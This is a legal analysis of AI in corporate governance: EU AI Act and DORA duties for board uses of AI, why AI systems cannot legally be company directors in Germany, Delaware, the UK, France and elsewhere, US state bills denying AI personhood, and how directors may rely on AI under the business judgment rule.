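**Summarising board papers** is not a listed use either, but papers about individual people need more care. The European Commission would exempt a program that compiles attendance records without scoring or flagging anyone, and one that improves the wording of promotion reports after managers have completed their evaluations. A summary of candidates' files is harder to exempt if directors read it before they choose, because it affects which facts they see. If the summary calls one candidate the best fit, the AI has evaluated the candidates.

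An AI used to select a chief executive is probably high-risk if it ranks or evaluates candidates. The main doubt is whether the employment area covers directors.

**Dismissing staff** is the clearest high-risk use. The draft covers systems that decide by themselves and systems whose output a human relies on significantly when making the formal decision, as when a board signs a redundancy list drawn up by the AI. It also covers AI-driven decisions not to renew fixed-term contracts, but not a program that only reminds a manager of a contract's end date. If no human took a real part in a dismissal, Article 22 GDPR could also prohibit it.

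It is less clear whether an AI that recommends closing a warehouse is high-risk. The AI might compare only rents and delivery times, yet hundreds of people could lose their jobs if the company follows its recommendation. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a system is more likely to be high-risk if it produces an output for each individual. This suggests the warehouse AI is not high-risk, but none of the Commission's employment examples involves such a closure.

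The Act does not classify AI uses as high-risk according to whether the decisions involved are routine or strategic. Mozzarelli and Schneider treat allocating work among employees as routine, but using AI for this is high-risk if the system relies on the employees' behaviour or personal traits. A merger is a strategic decision, yet using AI to decide on one falls outside the high-risk rules. The Act protects people from harmful uses of AI, but does not generally protect companies from their own bad decisions. Mozzarelli and Schneider argue that Article 14 oversight is too weak, but for many strategic decisions the problem is that the Act requires no oversight at all.

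### Whether directors count as workers

The employment area covers the recruitment or selection of natural persons, and the draft guidelines contain no exception for senior jobs. Under the draft, recruitment begins when someone looks for potential candidates, even before a formal procedure starts. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a recruitment agency that uses AI to search professional websites and produce a shortlist. An AI system that a headhunter uses to find possible chief executives could therefore be high-risk even if no candidate knows about the vacancy yet.

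The European Commission does not mention company directors in the employment chapter, but it draws on the EU Court of Justice's definition of a worker as someone who performs services for a certain period, under another's direction and for pay. The Commission cites *Balkaya* (2015), in which the Court counted the managing director of a German limited company as a worker under EU law on collective redundancies. That director held no shares and answered to the shareholders. A hired chief executive who reports to a board may also fit the definition.

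A non-executive director fits the word "worker" less easily, because the job involves supervising the executives rather than taking instructions from them. But the Commission interprets the employment area more broadly than that word suggests. It includes self-employed people whom an organisation has formally integrated, and covers selecting them as well as employees. This could include non-executives who receive a fee.

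The purpose of the rules supports arguments on both sides. The Commission justifies them partly by the unequal power of recruiters and candidates, which is less of a concern when a candidate already sits on several boards. But discrimination can also affect senior appointments. Hickman and Petrin cite research finding that Google was more likely to show men than women advertisements for highly paid executive jobs. They also warn that an AI might define merit by the characteristics of past board members, which would favour white men.

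Until the Commission or a court clarifies the point, the safer course is to treat any tool that ranks board candidates as high-risk.

### One assistant for every task

Directors might use the same general-purpose assistant to summarise papers and compare candidates. Under the European Commission's draft, an assistant marketed for almost any purpose is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. DLA Piper, which mentions Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT as examples of multi-purpose systems, considers this close to a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk.

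Article 26 applies to anyone who deploys a high-risk system professionally. Read literally, the article would require the company to assign a human overseer even if the board used such an assistant only for the harmless task of shortening its papers.

The assistant may stay outside the high-risk class when the board uses it for summaries, if the provider has clearly ruled out its use in recruitment. But if the chair then uses it to rank candidates, the company may take on the provider's duties, as in the earlier example of the store manager. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a company takes on these duties. A board can reduce the risk by checking the provider's terms and marketing and by agreeing in writing which tasks directors may give the assistant.

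### The board's responsibility in finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, also requires financial companies to manage risks from information and communication technology, such as cyberattacks and system failures. This duty applies whether or not a company uses AI on the AI Act's high-risk list. As Mozzarelli and Schneider explain, the company's management body has "ultimate responsibility" for preventing and reducing these risks. It must take an active part in directing the company's risk management and adapting it when necessary.

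DORA therefore makes the board responsible for technology in a way that the AI Act does not. A bank can assign oversight of a credit-scoring system to a suitable employee under the AI Act, but its management body remains responsible for the technology risk under DORA, even if specialists do the daily work. If an outside supplier's failure disabled the system, the board could not escape responsibility by blaming the supplier or the bank's technicians.

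DORA defines technology risk as circumstances that could compromise the security of a company's network and information systems. An attacker who manipulated a bank's merger software would create such a risk. But if the software worked properly and recommended a bad merger, DORA would offer little help, because the mistake would be in the business judgement.

### What EU digital law leaves to company law

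An AI director would fit poorly with the AI Act's rules if its vote decided appointments or dismissals. The system would be high-risk, and from 2 December 2027 a natural person with the necessary authority would have to be able to disregard or reverse its output. But a director whose vote can be set aside whenever someone disagrees with it is in practice an adviser. The Act contains no equivalent obstacle to an AI voting on a merger, and its vote could count like any other if company law allowed it.

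The Act does not regulate who may sit on a board, and DORA assigns responsibility to the management body but does not settle whether software could be a member. Company law must therefore determine who may be a director, which decisions the board may hand over and who is liable for them. Mozzarelli and Schneider believe that a robot director would not be possible in the EU today because AI systems lack legal personality, a reason unrelated to the oversight rules.

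## Who may legally be a company director

Company laws rarely mention AI, but they exclude it from boards by requiring a director to be a person, meaning either a human being or a legal person such as a company. Most jurisdictions accept only human beings, according to Bana and Julka's *The rise of AI board members* (International Bar Association, 2026). Others also accept legal persons, but Floris Mertens of Ghent University points out in *When Machines Call the Shots* (Duke University, 2023) that AI is neither.

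Suppose the shareholders of the supermarket chain vote to give its AI system a seat on the board. A human candidate would need to have legal capacity, meet the eligibility rules of national law, consent to act, go on the company register and be able to bear a director's duties and liability. The AI lacks legal capacity. Legal personality alone would not get it onto a German or Delaware board, because it would also have trouble meeting each of the other requirements.

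### Legal capacity

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to act with legal effect. Human beings have rights from birth, although children and some adults need someone else to act for them. A company acquires rights and duties by meeting conditions in a statute, usually registration. EU law gives software no comparable status. The chain owns or licenses its AI system, which cannot hold shares, sign a contract in its own name or defend a lawsuit.

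Legal personhood does not depend on skill. A baby is a legal person and can own shares, but an AI model cannot, even if it could draft the whole shareholders' agreement. Shareholders could not make a model a director even by unanimous vote, because they can choose only among eligible candidates, and creating a new kind of legal person would require legislation.

### Eligibility under national law

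National laws differ mainly on whether one company may sit on another's board.

In Germany, an AI system cannot be a member of a stock corporation's management board. Section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act, which the Munich labour law institute ZAAR reproduces, requires members to be natural persons with full legal capacity. The same rule applies to the supervisory board. It also excludes some humans, such as a 17-year-old, who does not yet have full legal capacity.

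In Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated, the *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A company can set qualifications in its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in addition to this requirement, for instance that directors must own shares.

Austria does not allow companies to manage a limited liability company (GmbH). According to a legal commentary published by Verlag Österreich, this is because a company can act only through natural persons, so appointing another company would merely postpone the question of who acts.

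The United Kingdom is less strict. Under the *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* (2006), a private company needs at least one director and a public company at least two, and at least one director must be a natural person. According to the government's explanatory note to this rule in the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), any legal person can fill the other seats, including another company.

The rest of the Act does not support reading "at least one" to mean that software could be a second director. The Act defines a director as a kind of person, and its rules on the company register cover only two types of director: individuals, and companies or firms that are legal persons.

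Parliament decided in 2015 to restrict the other board seats too. A new section 156A would require every director to be a natural person, make any other appointment void and create a criminal offence. But the ban is not yet in general force, and ministers can make exceptions to it. Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* describes the planned exceptions as "principle based". Under the present wording, they could not allow an AI to be a director unless the law first made it a person of some kind, because the ministers' power covers only "a person who is not a natural person".

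France lets a legal entity sit on the board of a public company but requires it to name a permanent representative. The representative has the same obligations and the same civil and criminal liability as a director appointed in their own name, according to French Business Law's unofficial translation, *Article L225-20 of the French Commercial Code*. The entity is also liable. Belgium likewise requires a permanent representative when a legal entity becomes a director, according to *Réforme du droit des sociétés et des associations* by Liantis, a Belgian business services group.

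| Jurisdiction | Who may be a director | Can a company hold a seat? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (public company) | Natural persons with full legal capacity | No |
| Delaware (corporation) | Natural persons | No |
| Austria (GmbH, managing director) | Natural persons | No |
| United Kingdom | Natural and legal persons, including at least one natural person | Yes, but not as sole director |
| France (public company) | Natural and legal persons | Yes, through a permanent representative |
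| Belgium (public company) | Natural and legal persons | Yes, through a permanent representative |

French law allows a company to sit on a board, but still requires a human representative who is liable for how they vote. Suppose the chain's parent company sits on the board of a French supplier, with its finance director as representative. If she votes for something unlawful, a claimant can sue both her and the parent. An AI could analyse the papers for her, but it could not replace her, because it could not incur the liability that comes with the role.

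EU law mostly leaves member states to decide who may be a company director. The European Company, or SE, is an existing EU-wide form for public companies. Its statutes may allow a legal entity to sit on the board if national law does not forbid it, but the entity must designate a natural person to carry out its functions. The Commission has proposed a further form, known as EU Inc. or the "28th regime". It would be optional, so its rules on directors would not apply to companies that kept their national form.

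### Consent and registration

A person cannot become a director against their will, because the job brings duties and possible liability. In the UK, the company must tell the registrar that a new director has consented to act. Consent matters because it binds whoever gives it. The chain's AI could produce the sentence "I accept the appointment", but that sentence would bind nobody. If an executive had prompted the system to write it, it would express only the executive's intention.

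A company has 14 days to notify the registrar of a new director. If the director is an individual, the notice must include a name, date of birth, nationality and home address. If the director is another company, it must include the principal office, the legal form and, where there is one, a registration number. An AI has none of the personal details, and a product name or version number would not make it a company.

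France also requires a company that sits on a public company's board to name in the commercial register the human who serves as its permanent representative, according to the Paris commercial court registry's *Déclaration au RCS des représentants de personne morale dirigeante*.

Since 18 November 2025, individuals in the UK have also had to verify their identity before they act as directors. According to Companies House, the UK company registry, they can do so online with a biometric passport, a British driving licence or certain other photo documents, and must give their current address and the year they moved in. Existing directors had up to a year to comply. By November 2026, about 90% of live companies had complied and the registry had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy*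 (2026).

Parliament introduced these checks to combat fraud, but they also make it harder to register software under an invented human name. The Insolvency Service announced its first prosecutions to enforce the checks in September 2026 (*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026), and enforcement has since included fines and disqualifications.

The check establishes who the director is but doesn't show who makes her decisions. If an employee of the chain verified her identity and then followed the AI's output when voting, the register would still be correct. She would be the director, with all of a director's duties, whatever the company called the arrangement.

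Skipping the identity check also has milder consequences than lacking legal capacity. Under Part 10 of the Companies Act 2006, an unverified individual who acts as a director commits an offence, but their acts remain valid. The law therefore still treats an unverified human as a director, but not an AI, which lacks legal capacity.

### Fitness tests for banks and insurers

Banks and insurers must satisfy financial supervisors as well as company law. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, members of a bank's management body need a good reputation, sufficient knowledge, skills and experience, and enough time for the role. They must also act with honesty, integrity and independence of mind. Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, requires the people who run an insurer to be "fit", meaning qualified and experienced, and "proper", meaning of good repute and integrity. The European Central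 Bank assesses the board members of the euro area's largest banks, and national supervisors assess most others.

An AI would do well on part of such a test. It might answer every technical question about bank capital, and commitments to other boards would not limit its time. Reputation would be harder to assess, because a supervisor examines a candidate's convictions, past insolvencies and conduct in earlier jobs, and software has no such history. The supervisor could test the software instead, but the result might no longer apply after the supplier's next update. Independence of mind would also be doubtful if the chief executive's staff had written the system's instructions.

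Passing these tests would not make an AI eligible to be a director. A German bank organised as a public company must still have natural persons as directors, so its supervisor would have no reason to assess the AI's competence in banking.

### Duties and liability

In the UK, each director owes the company seven general duties, including duties to promote its success, exercise independent judgment and avoid conflicts of interest. The company can claim compensation from a director who breaches them, and a court can disqualify a director for serious misconduct. Shareholders can also remove a director by ordinary resolution.

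None of this works well on software, because an AI has no money to pay compensation and no career that disqualification could end. Mertens adds that it earns nothing and has no interests of its own, so performance pay would not motivate it. Its owners could program it to pursue the company's interests, but that would not guarantee that it followed every applicable law. He concludes that lawmakers who wanted AI directors would have to set requirements for the code in advance.

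Companies sit on French boards even though they have no body to imprison and no conscience, so an AI's lack of both does not in itself settle whether it could be a director. Unlike an AI, however, a company has its own property and a human representative who shares its liability. Insurance alone would not make up for this difference, because directors' liability insurance covers claims against a director, and nobody can bring a claim against an AI. An insurer could cover the chain or the software firm, but it would then be insuring their liability.

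In the UK, a director facing removal has the right to speak at the shareholders' meeting, which gives some protection to a director who has annoyed the majority. But an AI director's supplier could replace the model overnight with one that has different judgement, without any shareholder vote. Executives who controlled the system's settings could do much the same.

### American laws and bills on AI personality

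The US states of Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures that prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine (Public Chapter 781, in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, 2025). The sponsors had also wanted to exclude machines from "life" and "natural person". In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they mentioned AI-powered robots that companies had appointed as chief executives.

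These laws deal with legal personality and affect company boards only indirectly. The Ohio bill *H. B. No. 469* would restrict board membership directly. It would bar AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and make any such appointment void. It would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or bearing liability.

Under the Ohio bill, the owner or user who directed or employed an AI would be responsible for harm it caused. The AI's developer could be liable for a defect in the design or instructions. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. But the bill's definition of an owner includes anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, so if an AI harmed the chain's customers, the chain and the software firm might each argue that the other was the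 owner who had directed it.

Representative Thad Claggett's bill has made little progress. It went to the House technology committee on 1 October 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists hearings on 21 October and 4 November. Ohio House's *House Bill 469* still showed the bill in committee in April 2026. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

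Missouri legislators considered a similar ban on AI officers, directors and managers in the House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* in 2026. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed a bill to deny AI legal personality, arguing that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that the bill had passed the House and then a Senate committee. It appears to have gone no further. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) dates its latest action to 21 April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules. Maynard told HPPR that he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas.

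Such bans would often change little for directors, since natural-person rules like Delaware's already exclude AI. They would matter more for officers, the executives who run a company day to day. The Delaware Code's section on officers does not require them to be natural persons, and it leaves their titles, duties and selection largely to the bylaws and the board. A company could therefore announce an "AI chief executive" without breaching the rule on directors, as long as the AI had no board seat. The company would still need someone with legal capacity to sign contracts. Ohio's bill would make clear that an AI could not hold the title of chief executive.

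### If a company appoints an AI anyway

Some organisations have announced AI board members regardless, including Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which gave one a vote in 2025. Such appointments have no legal effect under ordinary company law, and Ohio's bill would make this explicit. The UK's Companies Act already makes the appointment of a child under 16 or a disqualified person void, and it would be odd to treat the appointment of software as valid. Delaware's rule on directors does not specify the consequence of appointing an AI, but it requires directors to be natural persons, so a board cannot include one.

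A British company whose only "director" was an AI would also have no natural person on its board, so the government could direct it to appoint one within one to three months. If it failed to comply, the company and every responsible officer would commit an offence.

Where human directors also sit on the board, a decision can still stand despite the AI's invalid seat if enough real directors attended and it had enough valid votes. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of all directors for a quorum and a majority of those present for a decision. If the chain were a Delaware company with five board seats, four held by people and one by the AI, and the quorum counted all five, three directors would have to attend. The following results assume that the AI's vote and presence do not count.

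| Who attended | Result as announced | Votes without the AI | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people and the AI | Approved 4–1, with the AI in favour | 3–1 | Approved |
| Four people and the AI | Approved 3–2, with the AI in favour | 2–2 | Not approved |
| Three people and the AI | Tied 2–2, with the AI against | 2–1 | Approved |
| Two people and the AI | Approved 3–0 | 2–0 | No quorum, so no valid decision |

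In the third case, the directors would have wrongly believed that their proposal had failed. This could cause as much trouble as an invalid approval, for instance if the chain let an offer for a warehouse expire. A prudent chair would record the human votes separately from the AI's view, so that the result did not depend on the AI's status.

Under section 161 of the UK Companies Act, the acts of a person acting as a director are valid even if someone later discovers a defect in the appointment. This protects a supplier who signed a contract with a director whose election broke a procedural rule. The section probably would not validate the AI's vote, because it refers to a person and to a defect discovered afterwards, whereas everyone at the chain would have known from the start that the new member was software. In *Morris v Kanssen* (1946), the House of Lords also held that an earlier version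 of the rule covered a defective appointment but not the absence of any appointment.

The company's minutes would not help much either. Once the chair has authenticated them, the law presumes that the meeting was held properly and that the appointments made there were valid, until someone proves otherwise. Minutes that described the new director as an AI would themselves prove that the appointment was invalid.

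French law gives board decisions more protection in some situations. If a company appoints an employee as a director in breach of the rules on employment contracts, the appointment is void but the board's deliberations stand, according to a translation by French Business Law. A similar rule applies where a permanent representative's appointment breaches the requirements on the board's composition. Both rules concern candidates who could have become directors under other circumstances, so a French court might not extend them to an AI, particularly if it had cast the deciding vote.

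An invalid board vote does not necessarily free the chain from its contracts. If an authorised executive signed the warehouse purchase, the seller may be able to rely on the ordinary rules that protect outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. A dispute would then be more likely to arise inside the company, for example if a shareholder who opposed the purchase challenged the board's decision. The simplest remedy is for the human directors to reconsider the purchase and vote again without the AI.

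### The people behind the system

An AI cannot become a director, but the people who control it might. UK law recognises two ways someone can acquire a director's responsibilities without a valid appointment. A de facto director openly does a director's job, and the Companies Act's definition of "director" includes "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". A shadow director stays outside the board but gives directions or instructions that the directors are accustomed to follow. Directors' general duties apply to shadow directors as far as those duties are capable of applying.

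The AI is neither, because both definitions require a person. However, the chain's majority shareholder could be a shadow director if the shareholder sets the system's goals, changes its instructions before important meetings and expects the board to vote accordingly, and the directors regularly comply. Sending the instructions through software does not obviously stop them from being the shareholder's. A single intervention would not be enough, since the directors must be accustomed to following the shareholder's instructions.

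Kindylidi (2020), in *Smart Companies*, describes an arrangement in which a company's articles or a shareholders' agreement require the board to follow the AI's suggestions, but let the directors depart from one that is faulty or unfair. Such terms would make it easier to prove that the board habitually followed the system. A claimant would still have to prove that a particular person was directing the board through it. If nobody intervened after the chain bought a standard product, there might be no shadow director.

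The software firm is less likely to be a shadow director. Selling the same program to hundreds of companies does not amount to instructing one company's board, and the firm may not know that the board uses it. A consultant who configured the system and explained its recommendations each month would be closer to the board, but the Companies Act does not treat someone as a shadow director merely because the directors act on advice given in a professional capacity. The Act also partly protects parent companies. For the purposes of the general duties, a parent does not become a shadow director merely because its subsidiary's directors usually follow its instructions. A group that used one AI to steer all its subsidiaries could rely on that exception.

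An employee who attends meetings to read out the AI's votes, but has no influence on them, would be closer to a messenger than a de facto director. She could count as a de facto director if she chose which questions to put to the system, decided when to override it and argued for its position in the discussion, because she would then be doing much of a director's work.

The UK Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Holland v Revenue and Customs* (2010). A company served as the sole director of 42 other companies, as the law then allowed, and Mr Holland made its decisions. The tax authority argued that this made him a de facto director of the 42 companies. The court disagreed by three votes to two, because everything he did was within his role as a director of the corporate director. This defence would be harder to use for someone who controlled an AI that had been invalidly appointed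 as a director, because they could not claim to have acted for a company that held the seat. The decision still shows that influence over a board's decisions does not always bring a director's liability.

The properly appointed directors are easier to identify. They owe their duties to the chain whether or not they regard the AI as a fellow director. If they let its vote decide a takeover they had not examined themselves, blaming the AI would be no defence, because it was never legally a director.

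## What directors may hand over to AI and what they must still decide

An AI system cannot be a director, but directors can let it do much of their work. The limits depend on whether they delegate a task to it, rely on its advice or let it make a decision for them.

### Delegation, reliance and abdication

A board delegates when it lets someone else exercise one of its powers. For example, the supermarket chain's board might authorise the property manager to sign leases worth up to €1 million. A board relies on advice when it decides for itself but uses someone else's information, such as a surveyor's report on a warehouse. If the board agreed in advance to buy every warehouse the surveyor recommended, it would give up the decision, which lawyers call abdication.

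Boards may delegate and rely on others within limits, but they may not abdicate their responsibilities. Australia's Corporations Act details these limits, and *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, applies them to AI. Directors may delegate powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", but they cannot delegate directly to an AI because it is not a person.

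Directors can delegate to an employee who uses AI. They remain responsible for what the employee does unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the employee was reliable and competent and would act in line with directors' duties. Bell leaves open whether the employee must also be competent in using AI. He also asks whether a permitted delegation becomes a forbidden one if the employee lets an AI do the whole task.

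These limits apply to the board's own powers, so the chain can still use software to order milk. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, treats introducing AI into a company's departments as largely a business decision. The board has to weigh gains in speed and accuracy against the harm errors could cause, and consider whether the company has suitable data and staff who can use the system.

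The Australian Act also presumes that directors relied reasonably on information from a competent employee, a professional adviser, a fellow director or a board committee, provided they acted in good faith and assessed the information themselves. The presumption covers only information from people, so it does not apply to output that a director gets directly from an AI. The director may still use that output but would have to justify relying on it. The presumption can apply to a report that the finance director prepares with AI, but her colleagues may then need grounds to trust her use of AI as well as her knowledge of finance.

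A board abdicates if it commits itself, formally or in practice, to following an AI's recommendation. Langenbucher compares this to a board trading away its authority to a human, and considers it irrelevant whether anyone can explain the AI's recommendation.

It is less clear whether directors may give an AI a veto. If no takeover may go ahead without the AI's approval, the directors can still reject any deal but can no longer accept one on their own. Bell finds such a veto hard to reconcile with a board's collective decision-making. The chain could avoid the problem by requiring the board to reconsider any deal the AI rejects, since the directors would keep the final vote.

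### The business judgment rule step by step

Directors have to take risks, and some of their decisions will lose money. The business judgment rule protects them from liability for these losses if they decided properly. Courts examine how the directors reached the decision and mostly leave its commercial merits alone. To use the Australian version of the rule, directors must:

- make a conscious decision to act or not to act;
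- act in good faith and for a proper purpose;
- have no material personal interest in the matter;
- inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe appropriate; and
- rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests.

Germany and Delaware have similar rules but place the burden of proof on different parties. In Germany, directors must prove that they took reasonable care to gather appropriate information, while in Delaware the claimant must prove that the directors did not. Australian courts currently place the burden on directors, although some judges have suggested treating the rule as a presumption in the directors' favour.

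AI can help directors gather information, but its predictions depend on its data. Langenbucher describes a bank that wants to close branches and trains an AI on its customers' reactions in one region. The system may describe that region well but be wrong about the rest of the country. AI that learns from past data is also slow to detect new technologies and changes in customers' tastes. Directors should therefore ask what data a prediction is based on, even if they cannot follow the calculation.

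Directors must also check what they receive. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on the company's officers, employees and committees. To rely on an outside expert, they must also reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Courts review both requirements strictly, and the business judgment rule does not protect directors who fail to meet them.

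German directors must check whether an expert's opinion is plausible. In the *Ision* case of 2011, a management board increased the company's capital in a way that courts later declared illegal. The board said it had trusted a supervisory board member whose law firm had worked on the plan. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this defence because the directors should have compared the advice with their own knowledge and experience.

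That kind of check is harder with an AI. A good lawyer will normally stand by their advice against a weak objection, but Bell warns that an AI may give a confident answer and then change or withdraw it as soon as someone challenges it. If the chain's directors question a forecast and the AI lowers it, they still do not know which figure is right. Comparing the forecast with the results of earlier takeovers would be a better test.

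The **reasoning** has to be the directors' own. Bell considers it extremely doubtful that the rule would protect a director who simply adopted an AI's recommendation. An Australian court held in *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills* (2018) that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, but not if there is no arguable reasoning. "The AI recommended it" would probably fail this test. A director who doesn't know how the AI produced a sales forecast could still reason that its forecasts have been within 5% of actual sales for three years, and that the purchase would pay off even if this one were 20% too high.

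Directors also need a **record**, because they may have to prove years later what they knew and why they decided as they did.

### Why Langenbucher accepts opaque AI

Some legal scholars think directors abdicate when they use AI whose results nobody can explain. Langenbucher disagrees, arguing from two principles, ownership and trust.

Ownership means board members must make a decision their own and answer for it. They may not shift responsibility to someone else, even someone more capable, because the shareholders did not choose that person to run the company. In return, the law lets board members make business judgments, even though some will be bad.

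Boards have always had to decide without knowing important facts, such as how customers will react to a new product. Langenbucher calls these facts known unknowns and argues that an AI's prediction can be one of them. Her example is a pharmaceutical company that considers investing in research based on protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The board needs to know how reliable the structures are, what it would cost to test them, and how much the company could gain or lose, but not how AlphaFold found them. A board that weighs these points and decides to invest has still made the decision itself.

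The argument does not extend to breaking the law. Suppose a bank's board installs an opaque AI system to decide who gets a loan. The programmers program it to ignore gender, but it could still infer gender from first names and treat women worse. The board is not allowed to weigh the expected profit against the chance that the system discriminates, because it has no discretion to break anti-discrimination law. Whether the board may use the system at all depends on how courts interpret that law. They might accept a system that receives no data on protected characteristics, or they might prohibit opaque models for lending decisions.

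Explainability is therefore more important for legal compliance than for commercial forecasts. The bank could check individual loan decisions for discrimination if its model used a short list of known data and produced an explanation for each refusal.

Langenbucher concedes that the distinction between an AI preparing a decision and a board making it will often look artificial. The more closely a board follows the AI, the less of the decision it makes itself. The paper therefore proposes a matrix that sets the intensity of court review according to the subject of the decision and the board's dependence on outside help.

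| | Business judgment | Legal compliance and similar duties |
|---|---|---|
| Board relies little on help | Low scrutiny | Medium scrutiny |
| Board relies heavily on help | Medium scrutiny | Enhanced scrutiny |

An AI's place in the matrix varies with its role in the decision. A search engine that finds a rival's annual report is an ordinary technical tool, like a calculator, but an AI whose valuation determines the price has as much influence as an outside expert. Langenbucher developed the matrix from German and Delaware rules on human helpers, so it is a proposal for how courts should treat AI. It does not specify exactly what directors must do to satisfy each level of scrutiny.

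### The matrix applied to a takeover

Suppose the chain's board is considering a bid for a rival. The rival is worth €700 million on its own, and an AI predicts that combining the two companies would produce savings worth another €300 million. The board offers €900 million. If the forecast is right, the chain gains €100 million. It breaks even if it achieves two-thirds of the predicted savings, and loses €50 million if it achieves half.

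Directors who work this out can treat the forecast as a known uncertainty, look at what savings earlier takeovers achieved, and decide whether the risk is worth taking. If they offer €900 million only because the AI recommended that price, they can point to much less judgment of their own when defending the offer.

A takeover also involves legal questions, so different parts of it belong in different cells of the matrix:

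| Part of the decision | How the board uses AI | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to expand by buying a rival | An AI market report starts a debate about the alternatives | Low |
| What to pay | Directors test the forecast and choose a price themselves | Low |
| What to pay | Directors adopt the AI's price after little discussion | Medium |
| Whether competition authorities must approve the deal | Directors use AI to find the rules and work through them with the company's lawyers | Medium |
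| Whether competition authorities must approve the deal | Directors accept the AI's answer | Enhanced |
| Which of the rival's managers to dismiss | An opaque AI ranks the managers and the board follows the ranking | Enhanced |

If the board had promised beforehand to pay whatever the AI recommended, the level of scrutiny would no longer matter, because the directors would have abdicated.

If the rival is a Delaware company, its board could face closer court scrutiny than the chain's board for using the same AI to decide whether to accept the chain's offer. Delaware courts examine the sale of a company and defences against a takeover more closely than ordinary business decisions. According to Langenbucher, German law treats both as business judgments but requires the shareholders' consent.

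### How the AI Act may raise expectations of directors

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, are more worried about opaque AI. Courts defer to directors because they assume that directors make their own decisions, even when those decisions are wrong. That assumption no longer holds if the outcome is largely determined by a system that the directors neither understand nor question.

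The AI Act requires companies to document high-risk systems, anticipate risks and assign human oversight. It does not regulate boards, but directors approve these systems and supervise the managers who run them. Montagnani and Passador expect the Act's requirements to influence what courts regard as careful conduct by directors, even though no legislator has changed directors' duties.

Montagnani and Passador use the term "AI due care" for the higher expectations that result. Directors would need to understand the technology well enough to question it, look for risks before they materialise, and apply rule-of-law principles when overseeing AI. The duty of loyalty would also require them to weigh efficiency gains against a system's ethical implications and its effects on employees and others. Montagnani and Passador present these requirements as new interpretations of existing duties.

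They conclude that courts should defer to directors only where algorithmic tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". Otherwise, the business judgment rule would protect abdication. They also warn that the AI Act could encourage companies to produce documents instead of exercising judgment. The chain might have complete logs showing that a recruiter oversaw its ranking program, although she never questioned a result. A court that looked only at the paperwork would reward the chain for keeping it.

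The argument is strongest for recruitment and lending, where the Act sets duties that a court could use as a benchmark. From December 2027, a board that approved a ranking program without asking who would oversee it would struggle to show that it had been careful. Montagnani and Passador also apply their argument to strategic risk modelling, which is not a high-risk use under Annex III. The Act gives courts little guidance on an AI that values a takeover target, so any higher standard there would have to come from company law.

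Montagnani and Passador disagree with Langenbucher mainly about how much directors must understand. Langenbucher would let the chain's board use a forecast it cannot explain if it knows how reliable the forecast is and what an error would cost. Montagnani and Passador put more weight on whether directors can question the system. The American law firm Goodwin (2026) says directors who inform themselves through AI must also be reasonably informed about the AI, which is compatible with both views. Directors who know a system's error rate and the gaps in its data can question it effectively without understanding its internal calculations.

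### Whether directors may have a duty to use AI

If AI can improve a board's information, directors might breach their duties by not using it. Several scholars whom Bell discusses come close to this view. Florian Möslein suggests that the duty to decide on an informed basis may develop into a duty to obtain AI predictions. Patrick O'Malley thinks courts will increasingly ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have added value. Andrew Godwin makes the more modest claim that using AI to help make a decision can help show that the directors' belief in that decision was rational.

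According to Natania Locke and Helen Bird, directors who refuse to use a predictive AI because they cannot judge how it works might fail to act in the company's best interests, but directors who use it anyway might fail to exercise independent judgment.

The opposing view is that the amount of information a board needs is itself a business judgment, as a Delaware judge held in the RJR Nabisco litigation of 1989. A board with two days to respond to an offer cannot examine everything an AI might find. Bell considers a duty to search the whole "universe" of digital information potentially too prescriptive. He would have the board ask, "do we have sufficient and reliable information to make an informed decision?" The law firm Fenwick expects the business judgment rule to cover most strategic decisions about AI, but adds in *AI in the Boardroom* that a board could fail in its oversight by ignoring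 the legal and security risks of AI the company already uses.

Directors have no general duty to use AI yet. The Australian law firm Maddocks notes that no specific legal rules cover even directors' use of AI to summarise board papers. A duty is most likely to develop for tasks where AI is cheap, reliable and in common use. If the rival had 9,000 supplier contracts and most buyers used AI to search such contracts for unusual clauses, the chain's board would need a good reason to have its lawyers read only a sample of 200 instead. It would be much harder to argue that the board had to ask an AI whether the takeover was a good idea.

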